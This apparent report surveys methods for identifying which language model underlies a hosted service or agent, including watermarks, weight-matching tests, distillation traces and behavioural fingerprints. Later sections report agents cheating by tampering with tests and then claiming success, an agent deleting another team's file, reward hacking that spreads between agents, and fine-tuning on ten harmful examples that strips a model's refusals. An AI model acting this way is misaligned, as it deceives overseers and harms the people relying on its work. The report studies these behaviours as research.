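An *output watermark* is a slight bias in a model's choice of words that someone with a secret key can detect. Most watermarks are designed to show where a text came from, not to help customers check which model they got. Cai and colleagues point out that a company may use the same watermark for several models, in which case the watermark can't reveal a swap between them.

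*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a separate mark for each model. Every model favours its own secret set of tokens when it writes a summary. An auditor counts these tokens and flags the summary if there are too few for the claimed model. Users must trust the auditor and anyone else who has the keys, since they could put the claimed model's mark on another model's text. Heavy rewriting could also remove the mark from a genuine summary.

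Legal duties to disclose the model are limited. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to businesses that build on them and to publish a summary of their training content. It also requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but not to name the underlying model. An agent's users may therefore have no right to information that the company behind it received. Disclosure also depends on the company telling the truth and on someone being able to hold it to account. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers they identified, and that four had since shut down.

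### The methods compared

The error rates below come from different models and conditions, so they are only a rough guide to which method is more accurate.

| Method | Access needed | Requests | Errors | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions (Pasquini and colleagues) | Replies from the service and every candidate | 8 | 5% wrong among 42 models; many more false alarms in some later tests | "This is model X", from a list |
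| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Replies from the service and a trusted copy with the same settings | About 250 | 5% false alarms by design; misses about 23% of altered models | "This behaves differently from X" |
| Letters, numbers and colours (Miao and colleagues) | Replies from the service and a trusted copy | 250 | Under 0.5% wrong for four models with matching settings | "This behaves differently from X" |
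| Knowledge questions (Fang and colleagues) | Replies from the service and the official one | About 100 to 700 questions | No false alarms on 16 honest services; no misses in 155 substitutions | "This is probably not X" |
| Unusual replies (*API-TAIL*) | Replies and the claimed model's weights | 200 | Up to 7% false alarms; usually misses 0% to 67% when 10% of replies are substitutes | "Another model wrote some of these" |
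| Token counts | Reported token use | A few | No known figure; the service can falsify the counts | "This has the same vocabulary as X" |
| Log-probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | Log-probabilities and earlier readings | 10 before and 10 after | Detects very small changes; can't tell their cause | "This has changed" |
| Asking the name | One reply | 1 | 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer in *Just Ask* | A weak hint about the family |
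| Digital signature | The signing company's cooperation | No extra requests | Fails if the company signs a false name | "The company says X wrote this" |
| Hardware attestation | The provider's cooperation and suitable chips | No extra requests | Fails if the chip or the published code is wrong | "These exact weights ran" |
| Cryptographic proof | The provider's cooperation | No extra requests, but heavy computation | Fails if the published code belongs to another model | "These exact weights wrote this" |
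| Watermark | The provider's cooperation and a secret key | One sufficiently long text | Depends on length and editing | "This came from company X", or from model X if each has its own mark |

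## What survives fine-tuning and distillation

A company that builds an agent may further train another company's model, which may itself have been trained on the outputs of a third company's model (the teacher). A user who finds the agent familiar could be recognising the base model, the teacher, or a habit that many models share.

A fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's vocabulary and internal layout even if its writing style changes, so vocabulary and weights are evidence of the base model. A distilled student usually picks up only its teacher's writing style. Style is therefore mostly evidence of the text a model learned from most recently.

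### Habits that later training can replace

Model makers usually train a base version first, which only continues text, and then train it further to produce an "instruct" version, which answers requests. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell these two versions of one Qwen2.5 model apart, and it was right 96.8% of the time. Their classifiers did about as well with some pairs of models from different companies, so an instruct model can write very differently from the base model it came from.

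The later training stages also seem to add some of the differences between companies. A classifier could tell Llama from Qwen with 81.7% accuracy using the base versions and 97.8% using the instruct versions. Part of that gap may come from the prompts, because the base models continued web pages while the instruct models answered questions. The first stage also creates differences, since the classifier could tell the base versions apart with at least 95.7% accuracy in the other five pairings.

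Formatting is probably the easiest habit to change. A developer can add or remove headings and bullet points with some training examples or a line in the system prompt. The words a model tends to use are harder to change. When Sun and colleagues asked models for plain text, their classifier could still tell which model wrote most of the replies.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals quickly. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) broke down GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. That may be one reason LLMmap, which relies partly on how models refuse, so rarely identified the parent of a fine-tuned model.

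Reasoning style passes from teacher to student. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1, and the students learned to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek measured how well the students solved problems but did not test how recognisable their reasoning was. Many products also show users only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

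The name a model gives itself is the least reliable clue to its identity, because a line in the system prompt can change it and many models give the wrong name even without such a line.

### Matching the weights

Someone who has both models' weights can test whether one descends from the other without looking at style. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, rely on the fact that the units inside a network have no natural order. If a developer swaps two units together with their connections, the model's outputs stay the same. Random starting values determine which unit takes which role, and ordinary fine-tuning leaves the units where they are. Unit 700 in a fine-tuned model should therefore still resemble unit 700 in its base. If the two models started from different random values, unit 700 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 700 in the other than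 to resemble any other unit there.

The test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the best overall match. It then checks whether paired units in each layer tend to have the same position. It combines the results across layers into a *p-value*, the probability of seeing such a strong match if the two models were independent. A tester who reports descent only when the p-value is below 1% will wrongly report it for about one independent model in a hundred.

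Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 21 public models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. Sixty-nine of the pairs had a common ancestor, and the test identified all of them, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the models was Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2 with 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2.

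Two models that learned from the same data don't trigger the test. Zhu and colleagues trained two nearly identical models from different random starting values and compared them at four points in training with four versions of the test. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many comparisons.

Someone can hide a model's origin from the basic test by shuffling its units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that matches the two models' units twice, using two sets of internal signals that must stay aligned for a model to work. If the models are related, the two matchings should agree even after shuffling. This test separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones and still worked after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to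 make Llama 3.2-3B. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but they behaved as valid p-values should on the 141 unrelated pairs.

Neither test can detect whether one model was trained on another's outputs. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random values, even if one then learned everything from the other. A model trained from scratch to imitate Claude perfectly would therefore count as unrelated to Claude.

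### The dispute over Pangu

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub about Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model whose weights Huawei had just released. The paper argued from those weights that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch.

HonestAGI's fingerprint was much simpler than the tests above. For each layer, the group measured how widely the attention weights were spread around their average, then plotted this spread from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together.

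Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied the accusation within days. *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (Reuters, 2025) reported the lab's statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used and had trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips.

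A correlation of 0.927 means little unless we know how unrelated models score. A curve over a few dozen layers contains very little information compared with billions of weights, and two companies that follow similar recipes might get similar curves. A reply in the GitHub discussion listed other pairs of models from different companies that scored above 0.8 on the same measure. If such scores are typical, 0.927 is weak evidence of copying.

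Huawei's statement doesn't settle the matter either, because a model trained on Ascend chips could still have started from Qwen's weights, and a developer can follow a licence while using the code it covers. Both models' weights were public, so a test that matches individual units, like Zhu and colleagues' second one, would have been far more informative than the curves or the denial. Someone would first have had to adapt the test to Pangu, which divides parts of each layer among many "experts" and uses only some of them for each token.

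### Comparing the next token

The weights of most commercial models are secret, so outsiders can compare only outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works because derived models tend to continue a text as their parents do. The tester sends the same random text fragments to a model and its suspected parent and records the first token of each reply. Fragments with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", don't help because almost any model would complete them the same way.

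The similarity *μ* is the share of the *T* fragments on which both models choose the same token:

*μ* = (number of fragments with the same next token) / *T*

No fixed value of *μ* proves descent, because unrelated models often agree too. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models that can't be its ancestors. The suspected parent must agree with the suspect significantly more often than every control model does, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

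Suppose the suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 1,200 of 3,000 fragments (40%) and with the closest control on 900 (30%). A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. If the figures were 36% and 35%, the gap could easily be luck, and the tester should make no accusation.

Nikolić and colleagues tested popular models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They didn't give the program a suspected parent, so it had to find the right one among 10 candidates for the larger models and 57 for the smaller ones. In the table, *precision* is the share of the program's claims of descent that were right, and *hit rate* is the share of derived models whose parent it found.

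| Fragments per model | Precision, 1–4 billion parameters | Hit rate | Precision, under 1 billion parameters | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more fragments finds more parents but also produces more false claims, because the program starts to pick up slight similarities between models that merely learned from similar data. With 3,000 fragments, precision was 90% to 95% and the hit rate was 80% to 90%. The hit rate can't rise much further, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases in one group and 89% in the other. When the program checked a single named candidate, almost all its claims were right.

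Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four chosen at random, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. Two medical models may give similar answers because both specialise in medicine, so a tester who compares them only with general models will mistake this similarity for shared descent. Users can easily make the same mistake. Someone who has used only one good programming model may think another descends from it, when both just write competent code.

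Similar outputs can mislead even when the controls are reasonable. Zhu and colleagues measured how far several models' next-token probabilities were from Llama 2's. The original Llama, which Meta trained separately, was closer than CodeLlama, which was built from Llama 2. The weight tests classified both models correctly.

*STEMMA* describes a newer test that needs only text from the suspect model but requires the source model's scores for possible next tokens, so a company could run it on its own secret model but its customers couldn't. The test labels both an unmodified copy and a fine-tuned descendant "related", so a match doesn't show which one a product uses. Both *STEMMA* and Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to avoid detection. Agents are harder to test because a harness surrounds every fragment with instructions and may turn the reply into a tool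 call.

### Traces of the order of training

Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test whether one model was derived from another.

The developer of the base model takes a large sample of its training passages and notes the position of each one in the training run. The developer then measures how probable the suspect model finds each passage and calculates

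*ρ* = rank correlation between (log-probability of the passage) and (its position in training)

If the suspect descends from the base model, it should assign slightly higher probability to later passages, so *ρ* should be above zero. Otherwise, *ρ* should be close to zero, even if the suspect learned from the same passages, because the developer shuffled them at random and an unrelated model's probabilities can't reflect that order. The false alarm rate is therefore known in advance, unlike in tests that depend on well-chosen controls.

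The effect is tiny, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With enough of them, Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained p-values of one in 100 million or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. The weakest results came from the smallest Pythia models. In three of those, fine-tuning had obscured the model's origin but also badly damaged its ability to predict ordinary text. The test also exposed a mistake in the documentation of a model that researchers often use. Its makers had listed it as trained on a deduplicated version of a dataset, but the evidence strongly suggested the version with duplicates.

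Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from text alone, which is closer to a user's situation. Their first method counts phrases that the text shares with earlier and later parts of the training data. It needed several hundred thousand tokens, or several novels' worth, to give consistent results. Their second method repeats the last part of the base model's training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. With a small OLMo model and 640 tokens of text, the typical p-value was about 0.006, but results varied widely. In experiments with tiny models, this method stopped working after fine-tuning on 1% as many documents as the original training used.

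Only someone who knows the order of the training data can run these tests. Anthropic could in principle use them to check whether a product descends from Claude, but the product's users couldn't.

### Tracing the teacher

None of the tests of descent helps identify which model wrote the training data, so the evidence has to come from the student's outputs. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small student models on text from several possible teachers, for tasks including summarising and answering questions, and tried to identify each student's teacher.

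Shared words and phrases were an unreliable way to identify a student model's teacher, because a summary has to use many of the original article's words whichever model taught the student. Patterns of grammar worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "a careful review" and "the sudden change" both became determiner, adjective, noun. Student models tended to prefer the same sequences as their teachers. Few readers would notice such a preference. The method can also only pick from a list of teachers, so it could name the closest one when the real teacher is missing.

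Sun and colleagues also warn that models trained on another model's text can inherit many of its idiosyncrasies. If two companies buy or generate training data from the same source, their models may resemble each other even though neither learned from the other. The resemblance would then be evidence, at most, of a shared source.

Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model without any visible sign in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a version of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that contained something other than plain numbers, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards.

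The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. To explain this, Cloud and colleagues show mathematically that if the teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher then changes slightly, a small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's. The same adjustment to the weights produces both the numbers and the preference for owls. In a student with different starting weights, the numbers don't correspond to that adjustment, so the student learns the numbers without the preference.

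Users can't read such a signal, since the lists look like any other numbers. But the signal means that an odd preference shared by a student and its teacher could have two explanations. If the student was built on another company's base model, it probably picked up the preference from text that openly expressed it. If both models have the same base, the preference may have passed through data on an unrelated subject, and a search of the training data might not find it.

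### Kimi K3 and Claude

The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and its competitor Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon who had written texts by these two models, and each judge attributed at least 89% of the texts to Claude. By contrast, Fable correctly attributed 77% of texts by Kimi K2.6, the release just before K3, to Moonshot.

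One possible reason is distillation. Desai and colleagues cite a joint advisory by US government agencies, which reports that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Moonshot campaign to collect Claude's outputs between May and July 2026, just before K3 came out. Anthropic describes a similar 17-day campaign by Zhipu in June and July, the months before GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic competes with both companies, and outsiders can hardly check its usage records, but the dates fit the change in style.

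The judges might also have answered "Claude" because they didn't recognise a new model and fell back on a familiar company. Opus and Argon had already attributed 88% and 93% of an older Kimi model's texts to Claude, and Desai and colleagues conclude that fallback explains most of the cases where the judges wrongly attributed an open-weight model's text to Claude. In those cases, the judges mentioned few of the traits that set Claude apart.

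All three judges noticed the same dry wit in K3's and GLM-5.3's texts as in Claude's. Opus also noticed endings that return to the opening, and Argon noticed spaces around dashes. The judges found these traits much less often in texts from earlier Kimi and GLM models.

Desai and colleagues' statistical comparison of style, which doesn't depend on any judge's familiarity with a company, gave similar results. It measured a distance of about 0.2 between two random halves of one model's texts. The newest Kimi and GLM models, including K3, were almost that close to the nearest Claude model, at 0.21 to 0.24. The same companies' earlier models were at least 0.27 from any Claude, GPT or Gemini model.

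Fallback alone therefore can't explain K3. The case for GLM-5.3 is weaker. Fable had never recognised more than about a quarter of the texts by any GLM model, so its failure with the newest one doesn't show that anything changed. Desai and colleagues also can't show that the similarity came from distillation. Moonshot could have acquired some of Claude's style from public web pages containing Claude's writing, or through data suppliers that used Claude.

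The newest models from Alibaba and MiniMax, two other Chinese companies, show that a model's style doesn't always reveal which model it was reportedly distilled from. According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected more of Claude's outputs than any other company and used them for Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7. Yet Fable correctly attributed 89% of texts by Qwen3.6 27B to Alibaba. If Anthropic is right, a model can learn from Claude without sounding like it, perhaps because Alibaba wanted Claude's programming skill more than its prose. All three judges attributed most texts by the newer Qwen3.8 models to GPT. According to the US advisory, Alibaba also distilled GPT-5, so distillation may explain that resemblance.

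MiniMax's apparent teacher changed from Claude to GPT within months. The judges mostly mistook M2.5, released in February 2026, for Claude, and nearly always mistook M3, released in June, for GPT. The statistical comparison showed the same change in news articles and opinion pieces. A user who had learned from M2.5 that MiniMax models sound like Claude would have been wrong about M3.

### When fine-tuning hides the style

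Further training can also remove the style that makes AI writing recognisable. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, had models imitate award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. AI detectors flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions and examples, compared with 3% of those from ChatGPT fine-tuned on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

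Fine-tuning also changed readers' preferences. Readers with postgraduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human imitations to those from models given only instructions, but they preferred the fine-tuned model's passages to the human ones. The researchers attribute part of the change to the fine-tuned model losing habits such as frequent clichés, the sort of cue that experienced readers rely on.

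This experiment tested whether detectors could recognise AI writing, not whether anyone could name the model. But a reader who can't tell that AI wrote a passage is unlikely to be able to tell which model did. The fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, which any company that wants a distinctive style for its product could afford. An agent may therefore run on a well-known model even if users don't recognise its style.

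The result probably doesn't extend to everything an agent writes. The researchers trained each model for one narrow purpose, and a model that sounds like a particular novelist in fiction might still explain a failed command the way it did before that training. OpenAI could presumably still have recognised the fine-tuned models from their weights.

### What a user can perceive

The signatures users can see are the easiest to replace or copy, and almost none of the signatures that best survive fine-tuning are visible to them.

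| Signature | Usually evidence of | Measured result | Can a user perceive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The base model | Fine-tuning normally leaves it unchanged; no known error rate | Only indirectly, through token counts |
| Matching units in the weights | The base model | Found all 69 related pairs (Zhu and colleagues) | No |
| Choice of next token | The base model, or similar training data | Found 80–90% of parents (Nikolić and colleagues) | No; the test needs thousands of prompts |
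| Memory of training order | The base model | Strong evidence for all but six of more than 40 models (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | No |
| Favourite words and tone | The latest training text, including a teacher's | Judges credited Claude with at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts (Desai and colleagues) | Yes |
| Formatting | Later training, or the harness | Asking for plain text cost a classifier five points (Sun and colleagues) | Yes, very easily |
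| Refusals | Later training | Ten examples broke down GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals (Qi and colleagues) | Yes, when one occurs |
| Reasoning style | The latest training text, including a teacher's | Students learn it; no known measure of how recognisable it is | Only if the product shows the reasoning |
| The name the model gives | Any of these, or the harness | 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer (*Just Ask*) | Yes |

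Suppose a company builds an agent on Kimi K3 without changing its style. A user who recognizes Claude's style perfectly would probably say that the agent runs on Claude. The user would be wrong about both the underlying model and its base, but might have noticed a real trace of K3's training data. If the company published the weights, a weight test would identify Kimi as the base and find no relation to Claude.

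Even a perfect ability to recognize writing style wouldn't solve this problem, because the two models write alike. If half the agents on the market ran on Claude and half on K3, and a user said "Claude" for every Claude agent and for 89% of the K3 agents, only about 53% of the "Claude" answers would be right. To do better, the user would need evidence from something the student model doesn't copy from its teacher, such as the token counts on the bill.

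## Signatures in what agents do

An agent that writes like Claude may still work differently from Claude. A user can watch which commands it chooses, which files it opens first, how it describes its changes and when it stops to ask questions. Programs can identify agents from such traces with high accuracy. But most studies compare whole products, so they can't show whether a trace comes from the model or the harness.

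### Pull requests

A *pull request* is a proposed change to a software project. It has a title, a description and one or more commits, which are saved steps with their own messages. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) describes a classifier trained on 33,580 pull requests from five products: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The classifier's 41 features included the length of commit messages, the number of bullet points in the description and the density of comments in the code.

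The classifier's average *F1* score was 97.2%. F1 is high only if the classifier finds most of a product's pull requests and is usually right when it names that product. But Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the average mostly reflects how easy Codex is to recognise. The classifier correctly identified only 57% of Claude Code's 458 pull requests and attributed 137 of them to Devin. If all five products count equally, the average F1 falls to about 89%.

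The most useful feature was the share of commit messages longer than one line. Longer messages could reflect a habit of the model, but Claude Code also adds lines naming Claude as co-author, and other products insert links or templates. A classifier that relies on these additions only detects a label. A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), removed such labels from the text its classifier used. Performance fell by only 2.6 percentage points, and F1 was still 96%, or 84% with the products counted equally.

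Nearly all the evidence in *AgenTag* came from descriptions and commit messages, and the code added almost nothing. Someone trying to recognise an agent would therefore do better to start with how it explains a change than with the change itself. The program was less reliable with agents it had never seen. Given one pull request from an unfamiliar agent and one from a familiar agent, it would rate the unfamiliar one as more unusual about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

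Both studies used product names as the right answers. If Cursor had changed its model overnight, the right answer would still have been "Cursor".

### Browsing sessions

Some work on web agents has the same limitation. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes complete agent systems by their traffic timing, network connections and browser behaviour. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) instead ran 14 models in one harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots and carries out its clicks and keystrokes. The agents answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon while a script recorded every click, scroll and key press and when it happened.

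A classifier trained on these records reached an average F1 of about 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. In the main tests, scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96. Since the harness was the same throughout, the differences the classifier detected must have come from the models or the way they were served.

Timing was the best clue, especially how long an agent paused and how much its pauses varied. Adding random delays sharply reduced accuracy, but retraining the classifier on delayed sessions largely restored it. The retrained classifier relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and how often they followed links. Changing the software that served the models had a smaller effect. With three models, a classifier trained on one serving program still scored 0.83 to 0.84 on another. The researchers did not vary the hardware, which could also affect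 the pauses.

The classifier also did better with more recorded events, scoring 0.27 after ten, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. A user who recognises an agent from its first few clicks would be doing much better than the classifier.

More capable models were no easier to recognise. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and was recognised with an F1 of 0.69, while the small model UI-TARS answered 3% correctly and was recognised with an F1 of 0.90. The habits also depended heavily on the task. A classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested on another scored 0.41 to 0.50, and one trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, scored 0.26 to 0.30. By analogy, a developer who knows a model from fixing bugs may not recognise it when it writes documentation.

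### Familiar harness, unfamiliar model

Claude Code can run on models other than Claude. *AI圈上演神级互撕！Codex、Claude Code两位负责人公开对喷* (冬梅, 2026) describes how Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, showed developers in July 2026 how to run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol inside Claude Code. The developer leaves Claude Code unmodified and runs a small program that redirects its requests to another company's model. The interface, tools and permissions stay the same. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, confirmed in August that Anthropic allows this. According to The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models*, some developers do it to save money.

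The developer who sets this up knows which model is running, but a colleague who sees only the screen or the pull request may not. If Claude Code still adds its usual co-author line, the pull request will credit Claude for work that GPT did.

The harness also limits which habits a model can show. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found that Aider gives the model no tools while SWE-agent gives it 35. A model that always searches the files first in SWE-agent can't do so in the same way in Aider. According to the paper, comparing agents that differ in both model and harness cannot show which one caused a difference in behaviour.

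Researchers can separate the two with a *crossed design*, running every model in every harness on the same tasks. Here are invented figures for how often an agent runs the tests before it finishes.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% |
| Model B | 60% | 20% |

Someone who has seen only model A in harness 1 and model B in harness 2 might attribute the whole difference between 80% and 20% to the models. The full table shows that the model accounts for 20 points of that difference and the harness for 40. Most users are in this position, because they know Claude from Claude Code and GPT from Codex.

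*MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares agents on medical tasks, splits each result in such a design into parts:

result = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + variation between runs

In the invented table, the overall average is 50%, model A adds 10 points and harness 1 adds 20, which gives the 80% in the first cell. The *interaction* is the part of a cell's value that these effects don't explain, which is zero here. If harness 1 made model A test more often but had no effect on model B, there would be an interaction, and no single description of "how model A behaves" would fit both harnesses.

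### What happens when the harness changes

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested each of six models in two harnesses. The second harness, Browser Use, gives the model the page's text as well as screenshots. The table shows the F1 scores for identifying the model. Guessing would score about 0.17.

| Classifier trained on | Wikipedia, Midscene.js | Wikipedia, Browser Use | Amazon, Midscene.js | Amazon, Browser Use |
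|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Browser Use | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

A classifier that identified the models accurately in one harness did no better than guessing in the other. Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, but this doesn't show that the models' habits carry over, because the classifier could have learned separate habits for each of the 12 combinations. Some habits may still carry over in a form the classifier missed. For example, one model might be slower than another in both harnesses, even though both are faster in Browser Use.

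An experienced user who switches products could be in the same position as that classifier. But users also read what the agent writes, and text classifiers stayed fairly accurate when instructions changed, so patterns in wording may carry over between products better than patterns in clicks. None of these studies tested this on a working agent.

Researchers have also run crossed designs on coding agents, though to measure success and token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), from Sentient Labs, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most eight percentage points, while tokens used per solved task varied up to 40-fold. Each harness failed in its own typical ways with both models. This suggests that a user who recognises an agent by its characteristic mistakes may be recognising the harness, though the evidence is limited because the study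 covered only two models.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. One harness stops any command after 30 seconds, so agents in it spent part of their time waiting for jobs they had moved to the background. A user could easily mistake this waiting for a habit of the model. The harness's effect on token use varied by model. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

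Success on a single task is very weak evidence of which model an agent uses. In the same experiment, the task explained 32% of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. A developer who suspects a cheaper model after one failure may just have set a hard task. Over many tasks, success depends mainly on the model. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) compared models of widely different ability and adjusted for task difficulty. Among agents whose model and harness both appeared in other combinations, it attributed 81% of the variation in ability to the model, 14% to the harness and 5% to the particular pairing. But 93 of the models in its data had run in only one harness, and for most of those runs the data could not separate the model's effect from the harness's.

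### How many runs it takes to notice a difference

A user might try to recognise a model by how often it cheats, for example by tampering with a test so that it passes. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using.

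If a model cheats in a share *c* of runs, the chance of seeing no cheating in *n* independent runs is (1 − *c*)ⁿ.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance of 5 clean runs | Chance of 20 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 81% | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 66% | 19% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 3% | Less than one in a million |

Five runs without cheating are therefore good evidence against Grok 4.7 but hardly distinguish the other three models. A user could also suspect Grok after seeing cheating in at least two of five runs. That rule would catch Grok 82% of the time and would wrongly flag Fable about 1.5% of the time and Neon about 5%.

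Telling Fable from Neon takes far more work. A user who already knows Fable's exact cheating rate, 4.1%, would need about 200 runs of Neon to have an 80% chance of noticing that its rate is higher, at 8.0%, with a 5% false alarm rate. The user would expect about 16 cases of cheating in those runs, compared with about eight in 200 runs of Fable. If both rates were unknown, the comparison would take about 460 runs of each agent. Users can therefore notice large differences in conduct within a day's work, but they can't reliably notice a difference of four percentage points from memory.

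Gray Swan's own figures are uncertain at this level of detail. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives the confidence interval for that score as 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Neon's score.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the tracker's scenarios. A model with a rate of 50.9% might cheat every time in about half the scenarios and never in the others. A user who ran one task five times would then have about a 49% chance of seeing five clean runs, rather than 3%. Agents that share their work are even less independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated too.

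Users will also miss some cheating, because an agent that tampers with a test usually reports success. If a user noticed only half of Grok's cheating, the chance of seeing none in five runs would rise from 3% to about 23%.

How often an agent cheats depends on its instructions as well as its model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same cybersecurity tasks with different prompts, and the strictest warning against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. A company could therefore make an agent cheat much less by editing the system prompt, without changing the model.

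## Anonymous releases: guesses checked against the answer

In an anonymous preview, a developer releases a model under a code name, lets people use it for days or weeks, and then says which model it was. Anyone can then score the guesses users published beforehand.

### How a preview works

On April 3, 2025, OpenRouter opened a preview model to all its users for the first time. It introduced the model, Quasar Alpha, as a prerelease from "one of the model labs" (OpenRouter, 2025). The model was free, but OpenRouter and the lab logged every prompt and reply.

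The format has changed little since. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha*, the listing for an August 2026 preview, attributes the model only to an outside company that chose to stay anonymous. That company runs the model and keeps the prompts and replies, while OpenRouter only forwards requests. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), OpenRouter's terms first mentioned a separate licence for these previews on July 7, 2026.

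Developers who release a model anonymously hope to get opinions that their name hasn't influenced. 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测* (2026) cites OpenRouter co-founder Alex Atallah as saying that the platform and the developer wanted to see how people would use and rate Quasar Alpha without knowing who made it.

These previews come closest to a field test of informal recognition. People try the model on their own work, without a list of candidates or the model's real name to sway them. Many run it in a harness they already know. Claude Code, for example, was among the three apps that sent the most text to Ox Alpha. Someone who changes only the model in a familiar harness avoids the main problem with comparing whole products.

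An anonymous preview can test only part of what users claim they can do. The model is new, so users can't recognise the exact version and can usually name only its maker or family at best. They also know the model is unfamiliar, so a preview can't show whether they would notice a silent substitution.

OpenRouter tries to remove the most obvious technical clues. In Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), an OpenRouter employee recalls that the team had about a day to disguise Quasar Alpha. The team rewrote its error messages, because each company formats these differently, and changed the message IDs, which begin with "chatcmpl-" at OpenAI. They still expected "the nerdier people in the AI scene" to work out the source from how the model split text into tokens and formatted its tool calls.

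### Guesses about Ox Alpha

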